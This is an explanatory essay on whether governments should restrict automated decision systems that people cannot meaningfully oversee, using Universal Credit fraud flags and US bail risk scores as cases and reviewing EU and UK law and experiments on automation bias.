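# Restricting automated decision systems that people cannot meaningfully oversee, in welfare and criminal justice

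## The proposal and the decisions it concerns

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or gives an official a score or recommendation for making one. According to *Is This Not Enough?* (2026), a study of how Canada sorts visa applications, public bodies use such systems to allocate resources, assess eligibility, detect risk and triage applications, in fields including social services and policing. Some of these systems use machine learning, in which a program derives its own rules from past cases, while others only apply rules that a programmer wrote.

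Many laws let a public body use an automated decision system on condition that a person oversees it. Human oversight here means that a person reviews the system's individual outputs and can change or reject them. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to judge who is eligible for essential benefits. An agency can formally meet a condition like this by appointing a reviewer who has two minutes per case and no practical freedom to disagree.

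A proposal for reform holds that a requirement for human oversight should count as met only when the oversight works. If people can properly oversee a system, the law should require agencies and their suppliers to design the model and the reviewers' screens to support that oversight, and to give reviewers enough time, training and authority. The law should ban or limit the use of systems that people cannot properly oversee. This second rule strengthens the first, because an agency could no longer keep such a system just by having someone sign off on its decisions.

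The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy watchdog, considers oversight meaningful when the person's active involvement improves the quality of the decisions (*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, 2025). Oversight is nominal if the person is formally part of the process but has no real effect on its results.

Researchers who have proposed versions of this restriction disagree about what should happen when oversight fails. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) proposed that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using one for the decision at all, show evidence that the planned human oversight works, and then win approval in a democratic public review. Walter (2023), in *Human Oversight Done Right*, wanted the AI Act to require a test of human oversight for every high-risk use. If the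 reviewers failed the test, he proposed limiting or prohibiting the human oversight, which would leave the software in place. But in an opinion piece for The Parliament Magazine, *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, he argued that a system should not go into use in its current form if it has biases that oversight cannot prevent.

The two remedies fit different failures. A reviewer may add nothing because the software is better than the reviewer, or because the software makes mistakes that the reviewer cannot see. Dropping the reviewer makes some sense in the first case but none in the second. The AI Now Institute's *Ban or Restrict Local Government Use of Harmful AI Technologies* goes further than any of these by advising local governments to avoid such systems regardless of how good the oversight is, especially for critical decisions about people's lives and livelihoods.

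### A benefit claim and a bail hearing

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people of working age. New claimants without enough money to last until their first payment can ask the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) for an advance of up to the amount of that payment. DWP paid new claimants 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion in total, or roughly £570 each.

According to the tool's official record, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a machine-learning model then uses the claim data to compute the probability that the request is fraudulent. If the probability is high, a DWP employee reviews the available information and approves or declines the request. The employee does not see the risk rating and is not told that a model selected the case. DWP also sends employees a control group of requests that the model did not select, so they can infer less from receiving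 a case. Other requests go through automatically.

If the model flags an honest request for an advance and the employee approves it, the money arrives a median of one day late, according to DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025). If the employee wrongly declines it, the claimant has to wait for the first regular payment, normally about five weeks after the claim. They can appeal or ask again, and the underlying claim continues.

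Other fraud checks on the same benefit have harmed people far more. In *Risky business*, Stevens recounts a parliamentary debate of January 2022 in which the MP Kate Osamor said DWP had suspended the Universal Credit of 29 of her constituents, one of them for 11 months, after its Risk Review Team took over their cases. Jamie Thunder of the charity Z2K told the magazine Big Issue that a suspension can be devastating whether a human or a machine issues it.

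DWP has reason to check claims. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) puts overpayments of Universal Credit in 2025–26 at about £6.7 billion, or 8.5% of spending on the benefit, with most of it due to fraud. The advances model is a very small part of the effort to reduce these overpayments. Over three years, staff rejected about 7,000 requests that the model had flagged, which saved less than £5 million, according to a letter from the department's top official cited in Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*

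The other case is American. Police arrest a man, and within a day or two a judge must decide whether he goes home until his trial and on what terms. Before the hearing, software turns facts such as his age, past convictions and any missed court dates into a risk score, a number or category that estimates how likely he is to miss court or be arrested again. In many places the score comes with a recommendation to release or detain him. The judge reads the score and any recommendation, hears the lawyers, often for only a few minutes, and decides.

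If a judge detains a man who would have come back to court, he sits in jail without a conviction and may lose his job or his home. The judge can also err by releasing a man who then commits a crime and harms someone else. A court cannot give back days spent in jail, whereas a benefit office can repay what it wrongly withheld, though the claimant may have gone hungry or fallen behind on rent in the meantime.

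Unlike the DWP employee, the judge also knows the score before deciding. DWP's arrangement protects against automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output without enough independent checking. It also means the employee decides the request afresh and never examines why the model flagged it.

### Three roles for the software

In full automation, the software's output is the decision, and no official looks at the individual case. The automatic approval of an advance is an example that is harmless to the claimant. Data protection law focuses most on this role. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from LOTI, London's local-government technology office, explains that a person who faces a "solely automated" decision with legal or similarly serious effects has the right to obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result. It also notes that a British act of 2025 loosens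 the restrictions on such decisions, except where they use specially protected data.

When software makes a recommendation, as in the bail hearing, an official sees the output and makes the decision. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's public register of government AI, distinguishes predictive from prescriptive support. A predictive output estimates what will happen ("high risk of missing court"), and a prescriptive one indicates what to do ("detain"). A prescriptive output leaves the official less to work out and makes it more visible when the official disagrees.

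Software can also select cases for investigation or review, as the advances model does, without deciding their outcome. Governments often present this as the safe role. *AllotNet* (2026), a paper on distributing humanitarian aid, sets a rule that the system "may build a queue for human review" but may not reject anyone by itself. In November 2026 DWP was testing another such model, which selects Universal Credit claims for review. The department told International Business Times UK that staff would make all the decisions (*DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, 2026).

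Selection can do more harm than the rule suggests. The closer look can bring delay, demands for documents or a suspension, which the official who later clears the claimant cannot undo. The burden can also fall unevenly. DWP's fairness assessment found that the advances model flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, although staff rejected the flagged requests of both groups at about the same rate. For some age groups, the model flagged more requests and was right less often. DWP judged the concern minimal and said it would retrain the model. An employee reviewing single requests could not have noticed either pattern, because both appear only across thousands of requests.

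The choice of label also affects what the public can find out. In October 2026 an MP asked how many benefit claims AI models had referred for investigation each year, how many of those referrals had held up, and how the rates differed between protected groups. The answer, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave no figures on referrals and said that the department does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". The word "directly" makes this answer consistent with the existence of the advances model, because an employee comes between that model and any investigation.

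EDPS argues that a system that only makes recommendations can also be automated in effect, if officials accept its outputs mainly because the system produced them. Its example is a tool that police in Durham, in the north of England, used to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say and frequently followed the tool. EDPS therefore recommends that where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the agency should by default treat the system as if it were deciding alone, and organise oversight accordingly. A law that applied only to full automation would not cover the bail hearing or the flagged claim, where human oversight is most needed.

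### Rules, discretion and a compromise

Lawmakers' faith in human oversight comes from an older problem in public administration. Judges, caseworkers and police officers need some discretion to apply general rules to particular people. *Bureaucratic Silences* describes that discretion as a mixture of professional expertise, value judgements and rules of thumb.

Rules treat like cases alike, and citizens can know them in advance, but they misfire on cases their writers didn't foresee. Discretion lets an official respond to such cases, but it also allows prejudice, fatigue and inconsistency to affect decisions, so two defendants with the same record can get opposite results from different judges. Officials also make mistakes. The National Audit Office reports that errors by public authorities led to about £1.1 billion in benefit overpayments in 2025–26 and about £1.2 billion in underpayments.

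Software makes decisions more rule-bound. It gives the same score for the same inputs, which is much of its appeal to a legislature worried about biased judges or careless clerks. But like fixed rules, it can miss relevant circumstances. For example, a claimant's income records may conflict with what they declared for a reason the form has no field for.

According to Green, human oversight appealed to policymakers as a way to combine the algorithm's consistency with a person's judgement in cases the algorithm handled badly. It was also an easy political compromise, because it let the agency use its software while giving a person the final say, as critics wanted.

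The compromise works only if the official departs from the output in roughly the right cases. An official who always follows it adds no judgement, but departing from it freely brings back the inconsistency the software was meant to reduce. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price, warns that a combination of person and machine can have the weaknesses of both. It recommends that lawmakers say what the human is there for and regulate the combination as a system in its own right.

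Their advice to clarify the role exposes a difficulty for the proposal. A person in the process can correct errors, but can also show respect for the person affected, who may feel entitled to an answer from someone who can listen, and can be held responsible for the decision. A caseworker might serve the last two purposes well without making the decisions any more accurate. Such a caseworker would fail a standard based only on better outcomes, even though a claimant might still prefer to have one.

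### Two ways for a reviewer to go wrong

A reviewer can err by leaving a wrong output in place or by overturning a correct one. An override is any decision that departs from the system's output, and a wrongful override replaces a correct output with an incorrect decision. In the bail case, a judge who jails a man because of a mistakenly high score leaves an error standing, while one who jails a man the software correctly rated as low risk makes a wrongful override. Walter cites instances of both: British police greatly overestimated the accuracy of a facial recognition system, and American judges overruled algorithmic recommendations in ways that harmed defendants.

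Debate about oversight tends to dwell on the errors that reviewers miss. Wrongful overrides matter as much, and a little arithmetic explains why. Take a yes-or-no decision. Let *a* be the share of the system's outputs that are right, *c* the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of right outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides. After review, the share of right decisions is

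*a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

and review improves on the system alone only if (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *aw*. For a system that is right 90% of the time, *c* must be more than nine times *w*.

*Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, describes a hypothetical diagnostic program that is right in 90% of cases and doctors who are right in 80%. If the doctors always substitute their own view, and their mistakes are unrelated to the program's, then in 1,000 cases they correct 80 of the program's 100 errors but also spoil 180 of its 900 right answers. The number of right answers falls from 900 to 800.

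The calculation gives a different result for fraud flags. DWP reports that its advances model is about three times as good at finding fraud as a random selection, and it estimates fraud and error in advances at no more than £60 million of the £0.8 billion paid, or 7.5% by value. If a random sample of requests contained fraud at about that rate, fewer than a quarter of the model's flags would be right. The employee reviewing them would then mostly be clearing honest people, and would make fewer mistakes by tossing a coin over each flagged request than by declining them all. An override rate therefore means little by itself, because a high rate may be a sign of careless reviewers in one office and good ones in another.

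Counting errors also treats them as equal, even though one may cause a day's delay and another a month in jail. And agencies often cannot count their errors. DWP records a flag as correct when the employee declines the request, so its statistics count a wrongful refusal as a success for the model. A bail judge learns which released defendants failed to return to court, but almost never finds out which jailed defendants would have returned, because they had no chance to miss a hearing.

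## What makes human oversight meaningful

A law that accepts human oversight as a safeguard needs to specify what counts as oversight, and few laws do. Green based his criticism of oversight requirements on his 2022 survey of 41 policy documents from around the world. He searched for recent laws and bills on AI and privacy and followed up academic and press coverage of AI regulation. He also collected manuals, policies and court rulings on two disputed kinds of American software: the risk scores that criminal courts use, and a tool that helps child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, choose which reports of neglect to investigate. He kept 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance and ten documents about the American tools, all of which discussed how people should use or oversee an algorithm.

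Green then looked for the central principle in each document, without fixing his categories in advance. Twenty documents, all of them laws or bills, restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Fourteen, including all ten about the American tools, emphasise human discretion, meaning that the official must stay free to depart from the output. Arnold Ventures, for instance, which developed a pretrial risk score called the Public Safety Assessment, stressed that judges do not have to follow it. Only seven documents require human input to be "meaningful", and five of those are guidance.

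These counts don't measure how common each approach is, because Green searched for documents rather than drawing a sample. Eleven of the 20 documents in the largest group are also closely related: the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a parallel EU directive on law enforcement, and nine national laws that implement the GDPR.

Green found three recurring components of meaningful input in the seven documents that call for it, though none defines it precisely. The reviewer must have the competence and authority to reject the output. The reviewer must understand how the algorithm works, which explanations and transparency are meant to make possible. And the reviewer must consider all the information relevant to the decision, without depending on the algorithm.

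All three components describe the reviewer rather than the quality of the resulting decisions. Green argues that a definition of meaningful oversight is useful only if some of its components improve outcomes, and he doubts that these do. For example, American judges already have full authority to depart from risk scores, but he thinks they mostly use it badly.

### The wording in Europe and Britain

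Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour on automated processing alone. Article 22 makes exceptions for decisions when a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly agreed to them.

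Under guidance that the EU's data protection authorities finalised in 2018, Article 22 still applies when an agency adds a reviewer who approves everything, although a literal reading of the article would suggest otherwise. The guidance, as quoted by Green, requires oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". It also expects the reviewer to have the competence and authority to override the output, and to weigh it alongside all the other information.

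The EU's Court of Justice extended the article in another way in a 2023 ruling on the German credit bureau SCHUFA. As Rijo explains, the court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. On that reasoning, a public body's risk score might count as the decision even though an official signs the letter.

The European Commission has since proposed weakening Article 22 as part of a package of changes to EU digital law. According to *The Digital Omnibus*, by the campaign network EDRi, a draft compromise among the member states left this change out. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states settled their position in October 2026 and must now negotiate with the other EU institutions.

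The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 in Britain's version of the GDPR, and its rules on automated decisions have applied in full since February 2026. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Green had found the word "meaningful" mostly in guidance. The Act puts it in statute but does not define it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision depends on profiling, which means using automated processing to evaluate a person's characteristics or behaviour, as a fraud score or a bail score does. Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that specify whether human involvement counts as meaningful in particular kinds of cases.

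The same Act sets a much lower bar for the intelligence services. Their decisions are exempt from the equivalent rules if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". That exemption seems to apply even if nobody takes the opportunity.

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), proposed a fuller test in March 2026, in draft guidance called *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* ("ADM" is automated decision-making). Under this test, the reviewer should:

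- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors.

The reviewer should meet these conditions for every decision before it takes effect. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Having a person design the system or type in the data does not make oversight meaningful either. This test is stricter than the summary in the regulator's older *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling*, which described a solely automated decision as one with no human involvement at all.

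In its November 2026 report *AdTech 3.0*, the ICO still listed its guidance as "forthcoming". The guidance will feed into a statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's new statutory duty to produce an AI code of practice* (2026). Organisations may need the help, since the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that they implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

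The EDPS defines oversight by its results. Oversight is "meaningful" if the person improves the decisions, and "effective" if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, by preventing or reducing harm, promoting fairness, and making decisions better, more reliable and more accountable. The two definitions overlap almost completely, though the second specifies more of what should improve. The EDPS adds that it is not interpreting the law, so an agency cannot breach these definitions as it can breach Article 22.

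| Text | Key wording | What the reviewer needs | Must decisions improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | "based solely on automated processing" | Not stated | No |
| EU guidance on Article 22 | "rather than just a token gesture" | Competence, authority, all relevant information | No |
| UK Act of 2025 | "no meaningful human involvement" | Not stated, but the role of profiling is relevant | No |
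| ICO draft guidance | "active and not just a token gesture" | Authority, training, relevant data, review of every case before it takes effect | No, but the reviewer must be able to change them |
| EDPS on "meaningful" | "improves the quality of the decisions" | A position from which to monitor the system properly | Yes |
| EDPS on "effective" | "tangible, positive impact on outcomes" | Not stated | Yes, including on harm and fairness |

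The consequences of lacking meaningful oversight also differ between data protection law and the proposal. In data protection law, whether human involvement is meaningful determines which rules apply. If a British agency's reviewers approve everything, its decisions count as solely automated, but it may generally keep making them if it provides the required safeguards. Under the proposal, the agency could have to stop using the system.

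### Procedure and results

Under a procedure standard, oversight is meaningful if the reviewer has the authority, time, information and training to do the job, and actually looks at the case. The ICO's conditions and Green's three components are both procedure standards. Under a results standard like the EDPS's, oversight is meaningful if it improves decisions.

An agency can meet the procedure standard and still make its decisions worse. Suppose software gets 900 of 1,000 benefit decisions right. Experienced caseworkers then review each decision for half an hour, with the complete file and full authority to disagree. They correct half of the 100 errors but also overturn 90 of the 900 correct decisions, so the number of correct decisions falls to 860. This review could still satisfy every item on the ICO's list. Extra time also will not help a caseworker notice an error caused by a wrong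 database entry if the caseworker relies on the same entry.

Now suppose clerks with two minutes per case check only whether the software has counted a payment twice in the claimant's income. They correct 20 of the 100 errors and change nothing else, so the number of right decisions rises to 920. This review improves the decisions but fails the procedure standard, because the clerks ignore nearly everything in the file. The people affected by the other 80 errors get no real review.

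The clerks' case is a problem for a results standard because legal rights belong to individuals, while improvement shows only across many cases. A claimant wrongly refused by a decision nobody read gains nothing from a better average. The procedure standard is also easier to apply. An inspector can check staffing, training and permissions before a system goes into use, but measuring results requires knowing the right answers, and bail courts mostly don't know them for the defendants they detain. Even where the data exist, a regulator has to decide how much improvement is enough, and Baum and Laux (2026) point out in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that there is no ground truth for "safe enough".

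A results standard must also specify what the decisions should be better than. EDPS compares them with the system's own decisions, and a mediocre reviewer can pass that test if the software is poor enough. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, cite a review of more than 100 studies in which combinations of people and AI performed worse than the better of the two alone. In the studies where the AI did not outperform people, combining them improved performance. So a reviewer can improve on the software while the two together do worse than an official working without it. A test of whether an agency should use the system at all must therefore also compare their decisions with that official's.

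Wilson and colleagues recommend responding to any claim that there is a "human in the loop" by asking what effect the person has and what evidence shows it. This is the right question about an agency's system as a whole, but an agency that only had to answer it could keep the clerks who spend two minutes on a case. The ICO's conditions are not enough on their own either, because careful caseworkers can meet them and still make results worse. The proposal needs both a test of results across many cases, before the agency relies on its reviewers, and procedural conditions that protect each person.

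### Taking part, overseeing and hearing appeals

The word "oversight" also covers several jobs. Baum and Laux separate two of them by what happens if the person does nothing. In a constitutive role, the process produces no decision without the person's contribution. In a corrective role, the system produces decisions by default, but the person can stop or change them. They compare the constitutive role to a gate and the corrective role to a switch.

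One program might hold a benefit refusal until an official approves it, while another sends the refusal after a day unless an official blocks it. The official may see the same information in both cases, but when the office is overloaded, the first program builds up a backlog and the second sends refusals that no one has checked.

The DWP employee who decides a flagged request for an advance and the bail judge both have a constitutive role, but Baum and Laux would not call either an overseer on that ground alone. They reserve "human oversight" for people who are prepared and able to monitor the system and intervene so as to substantially reduce its risks. A clerk who must click "approve" on every case and does so without reading is necessary to the process but does not oversee the system. Baum and Laux see the same gap between Article 22, whose wording suggests a constitutive role, and Article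 14 of the AI Act, which requires effective oversight.

This use of "oversight" is narrower than the ordinary one, in which anyone who reviews an output and can reject it is overseeing the system, but it draws attention to work that no caseworker can do. People can correct a system by intervening while a decision is pending, periodically checking past decisions, or setting limits on the system in advance. Through periodic checks, an agency could discover that a fraud model flags foreign nationals more often than citizens.

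The person who runs a process often has to oversee it too. Baum and Laux warn that someone who runs a process every day becomes familiar with it but may lose the distance needed to criticise it. Where an agency cannot spare a second person to watch individual decisions, they suggest that someone independent review the overall patterns. They also suggest designing the system to show where the official's judgement departs from an independent benchmark.

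The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) distinguishes human involvement, which takes place while the agency is making a decision, from human intervention, which a person can request after a solely automated decision. A reviewer hearing such an appeal should meet much the same conditions as any other reviewer, and must also consider new evidence from the person affected. If reviewers regularly change decisions on appeal, the ICO says, the system itself may have a problem.

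An appeal corrects a decision only after it has taken effect. The agency has up to a month to respond, and can take two more if the request is complex. If software alone refused an advance on Universal Credit, a reply after a month would come when the first regular payment was nearly due. Twelve of the laws in Green's survey include a right to human intervention, but he objects that this right burdens people who have already been harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to use it. For the same reason, a low number of appeals is poor evidence that a system works well.

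Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a police force can withhold the usual information about an automated decision, and the right to contest it, where, for example, they would prejudice an investigation. The force must instead reconsider its own decision as soon as it reasonably can, with meaningful human involvement. The person affected then depends on the quality of a review they may not know about.

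### Three hard cases

An official who agrees with the software 99% of the time may be correcting its errors or adding new ones. Suppose the software is also right 99% of the time. In 1,000 cases, it makes ten errors and the official overrides it ten times. If all the overrides fall on errors, every decision is right. If they all fall on correct outputs, the number of wrong decisions doubles to 20. If they split evenly, the official corrects five errors and introduces five new ones, so the total stays at ten.

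The general reason is simple. With *a*, *c* and *w* as before (the system's accuracy, the share of errors corrected and the share of right outputs wrongly overridden), the override rate is

(1 − *a*)*c* + *aw*

while the gain in accuracy from the review is

(1 − *a*)*c* − *aw*

The gain from human overrides is the good overrides minus the bad ones. The override rate adds the two together, so the gain cannot be worked out from it.

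Green reads the EU and British guidance as implying that officials must routinely disagree with a system for their oversight to be meaningful. The ICO took a more careful position in 2019, judging by *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) on the law blog Data Protection Report. Decisions might count as solely automated if reviewers both routinely agreed with the outputs and could not show that they had genuinely assessed them. An official who routinely agrees with the system, but reads each file and can explain why, would therefore meet the ICO's test.

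A results standard could treat this official unfairly. When the software is nearly perfect, even a careful reviewer can improve very little and may go through a whole batch without finding an error. Baum and Laux argue that this vigilance still matters, because the reviewer would have stopped a wrong output if one had appeared. The agency needs to know whether the official catches errors when they occur. At 20 cases a day, an official would see a real error about once a week, so the agency would learn faster by adding test cases with known errors to the queue.

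Suppose an official overrides the software often but at random, rejecting every fifth output regardless of its merits. If the software is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, this spoils 180 correct outputs and fixes 20 errors, leaving 740 right decisions. In a report that listed only override rates, the same official might look like the most independent person in the office. According to Green, developers and managers of American risk tools cite overrides as a safeguard and as proof that the software is not replacing human judgement.

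An official who decides by tossing a coin ignores the relevant data and so fails the ICO's conditions. But an official who studies every file conscientiously might formally meet every condition and still disagree with the system for reasons unrelated to eligibility.

If bad software gets only 250 of 1,000 outputs right, rejecting a fifth of all the outputs at random raises the number of right decisions to 350. Taken literally, the EDPS's definition would count this as meaningful oversight, because the official's involvement improves the system's decisions. Green argues that if policymakers don't trust an algorithm without a large number of overrides, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

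An official who sees only the cases a system selects cannot correct its mistakes in the rest. Suppose 750 of 10,000 requests for a benefit advance are fraudulent, and a model flags 1,000 requests, including 225 of the fraudulent ones. An employee with perfect judgement would clear the 775 honest people flagged and refuse the 225 fraudulent requests, but the other 525 fraudulent requests would go through without anyone looking at them. Under the ICO's approach, 1,000 of the decisions have meaningful human involvement and the other 9,000 have none.

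Wrongly approving a claim costs the department money but does not harm honest claimants. It would be much worse if the software refused claims on its own and referred only the doubtful ones to staff, because no person would review the mistakes it made with high confidence. EDPS warns against assuming that a system will refer the cases it handles badly. The software may not reliably detect when a case is beyond its abilities, and even when it registers high uncertainty, it may have no way to pass the case to someone.

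The selection may itself count as a decision. In *What is ADM?* (2026), the ICO gives the example of a hospital sorting incoming patients by predicted risk. If no person is meaningfully involved in the sorting, it is automated decision-making, even though doctors treat the patients afterwards. By the same reasoning, choosing claimants for a fraud check could be an automated decision if the check itself has serious effects, which would probably include a suspension of several months but not a delay of one day.

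The employee in this case, however skilled, cannot find out how the software treats the people it did not select. The agency could find out by also sending staff a random sample of those people's cases. DWP's control group of unflagged requests could serve this purpose.

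## Whether people catch a system's mistakes

The proposal assumes that reviewers often correct too few of a system's errors to make up for the correct outputs they wrongly change. Green reviewed the research and went further, concluding that, according to the vast majority of it, "people cannot reliably perform any of the desired oversight functions". The experiments support a weaker conclusion, that people usually decide better with a good system's advice than without it, but still worse than the system would alone. They are most likely to improve on the system in tasks where they already outperformed it.

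Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is the tendency to prefer human judgement even when the evidence shows that an algorithm is more accurate. It leads people to override a system wrongly, whereas automation bias leads them to leave its errors uncorrected. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), a paper on how people decide when a risk score is wrong, suggests that the type of task and the level of automation indicate which tendency will dominate.

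### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias covers errors of omission, where the reviewer doesn't notice that the system has gone wrong, and errors of commission, where the reviewer follows the system without considering evidence against it. A caseworker makes an error of omission by approving a refusal without noticing that the software counted the same payment twice. The caseworker makes an error of commission by refusing a claim based on the software's income figure without considering a payslip in the file that contradicts it.

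Even experienced specialists can miss a system's mistakes. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a paper on how AI changes the role of human judgement, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which radiologists did a familiar task, assessing mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45%. Accuracy also fell among the more experienced radiologists, though by less.

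Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, complex tasks and time pressure may increase overreliance, while having to answer to others for a decision reduces automation bias. An elected judge in a public courtroom may therefore be less prone to this bias than a caseworker with a long queue and a daily target.

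Reviewers also stop looking for errors when the software is nearly always right, because careful checking rarely finds any. In an experiment by Dell'Acqua (2022), also reported in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, recruiters with a higher-quality AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. An agency that improves its model may therefore make its reviewers less effective.

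This kind of reliance can build up over time. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) summarises his own social psychology research, which found that people came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that supported their deliberation. When a direct-answer system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were worse at detecting even obvious errors. He thinks time pressure and productivity targets at work add to the effect, because an official may lose more by questioning the system than by accepting its output. His article gives no effect sizes, so it is evidence of the effect's direction but not its size.

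A correct output can also cause problems when it covers only part of the decision. A bail judge has to weigh the risk that a defendant will miss court against the defendant's liberty, and a risk score measures only the risk. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, pointed out that more accurate predictions may not improve decisions if they make people more attentive to risk at the expense of other values. Green reports experiments in which judges, law students and laypeople made simulated bail and sentencing decisions. When they had a risk score, they gave risk more weight relative to other considerations without realising it.

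The effect may also occur outside courts. *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, the abstract of a NeurIPS talk about Green and Chen's experiments on bail and lending, reports that participants became more risk-averse when they saw algorithmic risk assessments. An agency that tested its reviewers only by counting the wrong predictions they corrected would miss this change, because it can occur even when every score is accurate.

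The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made a more general argument in a 1983 paper on the ironies of automation. As Green presents it, asking people to oversee automated systems gives them "an impossible task". An organisation usually installs a machine because it outperforms the people who did the job before, but then asks people to judge whether the machine is doing the job properly. They also get less practice once the machine takes over, so their own skill declines.

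Bainbridge's argument is strongest when the reviewer and the machine have the same information. A reviewer who has information the machine lacks may be able to catch its mistakes. Suppose software flags a claimant for failing to report a change of address, but the caseworker knows from a phone call that the claimant was in hospital. The caseworker can correct this error even if the software is more accurate than the caseworker across all claims.

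### Laypeople predicting risk

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, tested people in a situation close to the one Bainbridge described. They built a risk score from the records of 47,141 felony defendants whom American courts had released before trial. The score was about as accurate as those that courts use. They then recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept the data from 554 people who passed attention and comprehension checks.

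Each participant read short profiles of 25 defendants and estimated the chance that each would miss court or be arrested again before trial. Green and Chen randomly assigned participants to see only the profiles or to see the risk score as well. They knew what each defendant had really done, and paid participants more for better predictions. If *p* is the predicted probability and *o* is 1 for a defendant who broke the terms of release and 0 for one who didn't, the reward for a prediction was

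1 − (*p* − *o*)²

A perfect prediction scores 1, and a prediction of 50% always scores 0.75. The false positive rate below is the share of compliant defendants whom the predictions classified as high-risk at a 50% threshold.

| | Average reward | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| People without the score | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People with the score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| The score alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

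Seeing the score closed almost 60% of the gap in reward between unaided people and the software, and almost 40% of the gap in false positives. But participants could have closed both gaps completely by copying the score. Of those who saw it, 24% did better than the software and 64% did worse.

About 30% of the released defendants in the full data broke the terms of their release. If the rate was the same among the defendants in the experiment, someone who answered 30% every time, without reading any profiles, would have earned about 0.79. Participants who read the profiles and saw the score did no better than that, and the score itself did only slightly better.

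The more confident participants were, the worse they performed, and their ratings of the score's accuracy had no significant relationship with how accurate it had been on the defendants they saw. *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, which Green and Chen published later in 2019, reported a second experiment, in which 1,156 people predicted the behaviour of defendants and 732 predicted whether borrowers would default. In the basic version, showing people the score closed 46% of the gap for defendants and 68% for borrowers. The researchers also tried several other ways of presenting the score, including one in which participants learned the true outcome after every case. In every version, participants failed to adjust their reliance on the score to how well it was performing.

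In the first experiment, people also used the score differently depending on the defendant's race. When the score was higher than unaided participants' average estimate for a defendant, seeing it moved predictions 68% of the way towards the score for Black defendants and 54% for white defendants. Participants who saw the score went above it in 30% of their predictions about Black defendants and 22% of those about white defendants.

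Race itself did not explain those upward departures once Green and Chen controlled for other characteristics. Participants raised their estimates for defendants with more arrests and convictions, who were more often Black. The score had already taken those records into account, so participants in effect counted them twice. Judges with no hostility to Black defendants could make the same mistake.

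### Professionals and civil servants

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested people who make similar decisions for a living. In 2023, it recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for the experiment reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues). Each professional chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan, using the applicants' gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score.

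The applicants were real people who had taken part earlier. Job applicants had added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. Loan applicants had received money to invest and decided how much of the proceeds to send back. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

About a third of the professionals decided without a model. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" model that did not use gender or nationality, and the rest saw those from a "generic" model that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told participants which model they had and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

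Participants mostly relied on their own judgement. Even when the model's overall grade for one applicant was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, close to chance. Most would have earned more by always following the recommendation, whichever model they had. Participants with a model earned no more than those without one. Green and Chen's participants, by contrast, had put more weight on the score than on their own judgement.

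Even this weak influence changed who got the jobs and loans. Unaided participants favoured women, those with the fair model favoured neither sex, and those with the generic model favoured men. The generic model also led participants to discriminate against Italian applicants, while the fair model did not reduce bias by nationality. The professionals followed the two models about equally, so the warning about discrimination did not make them noticeably more sceptical.

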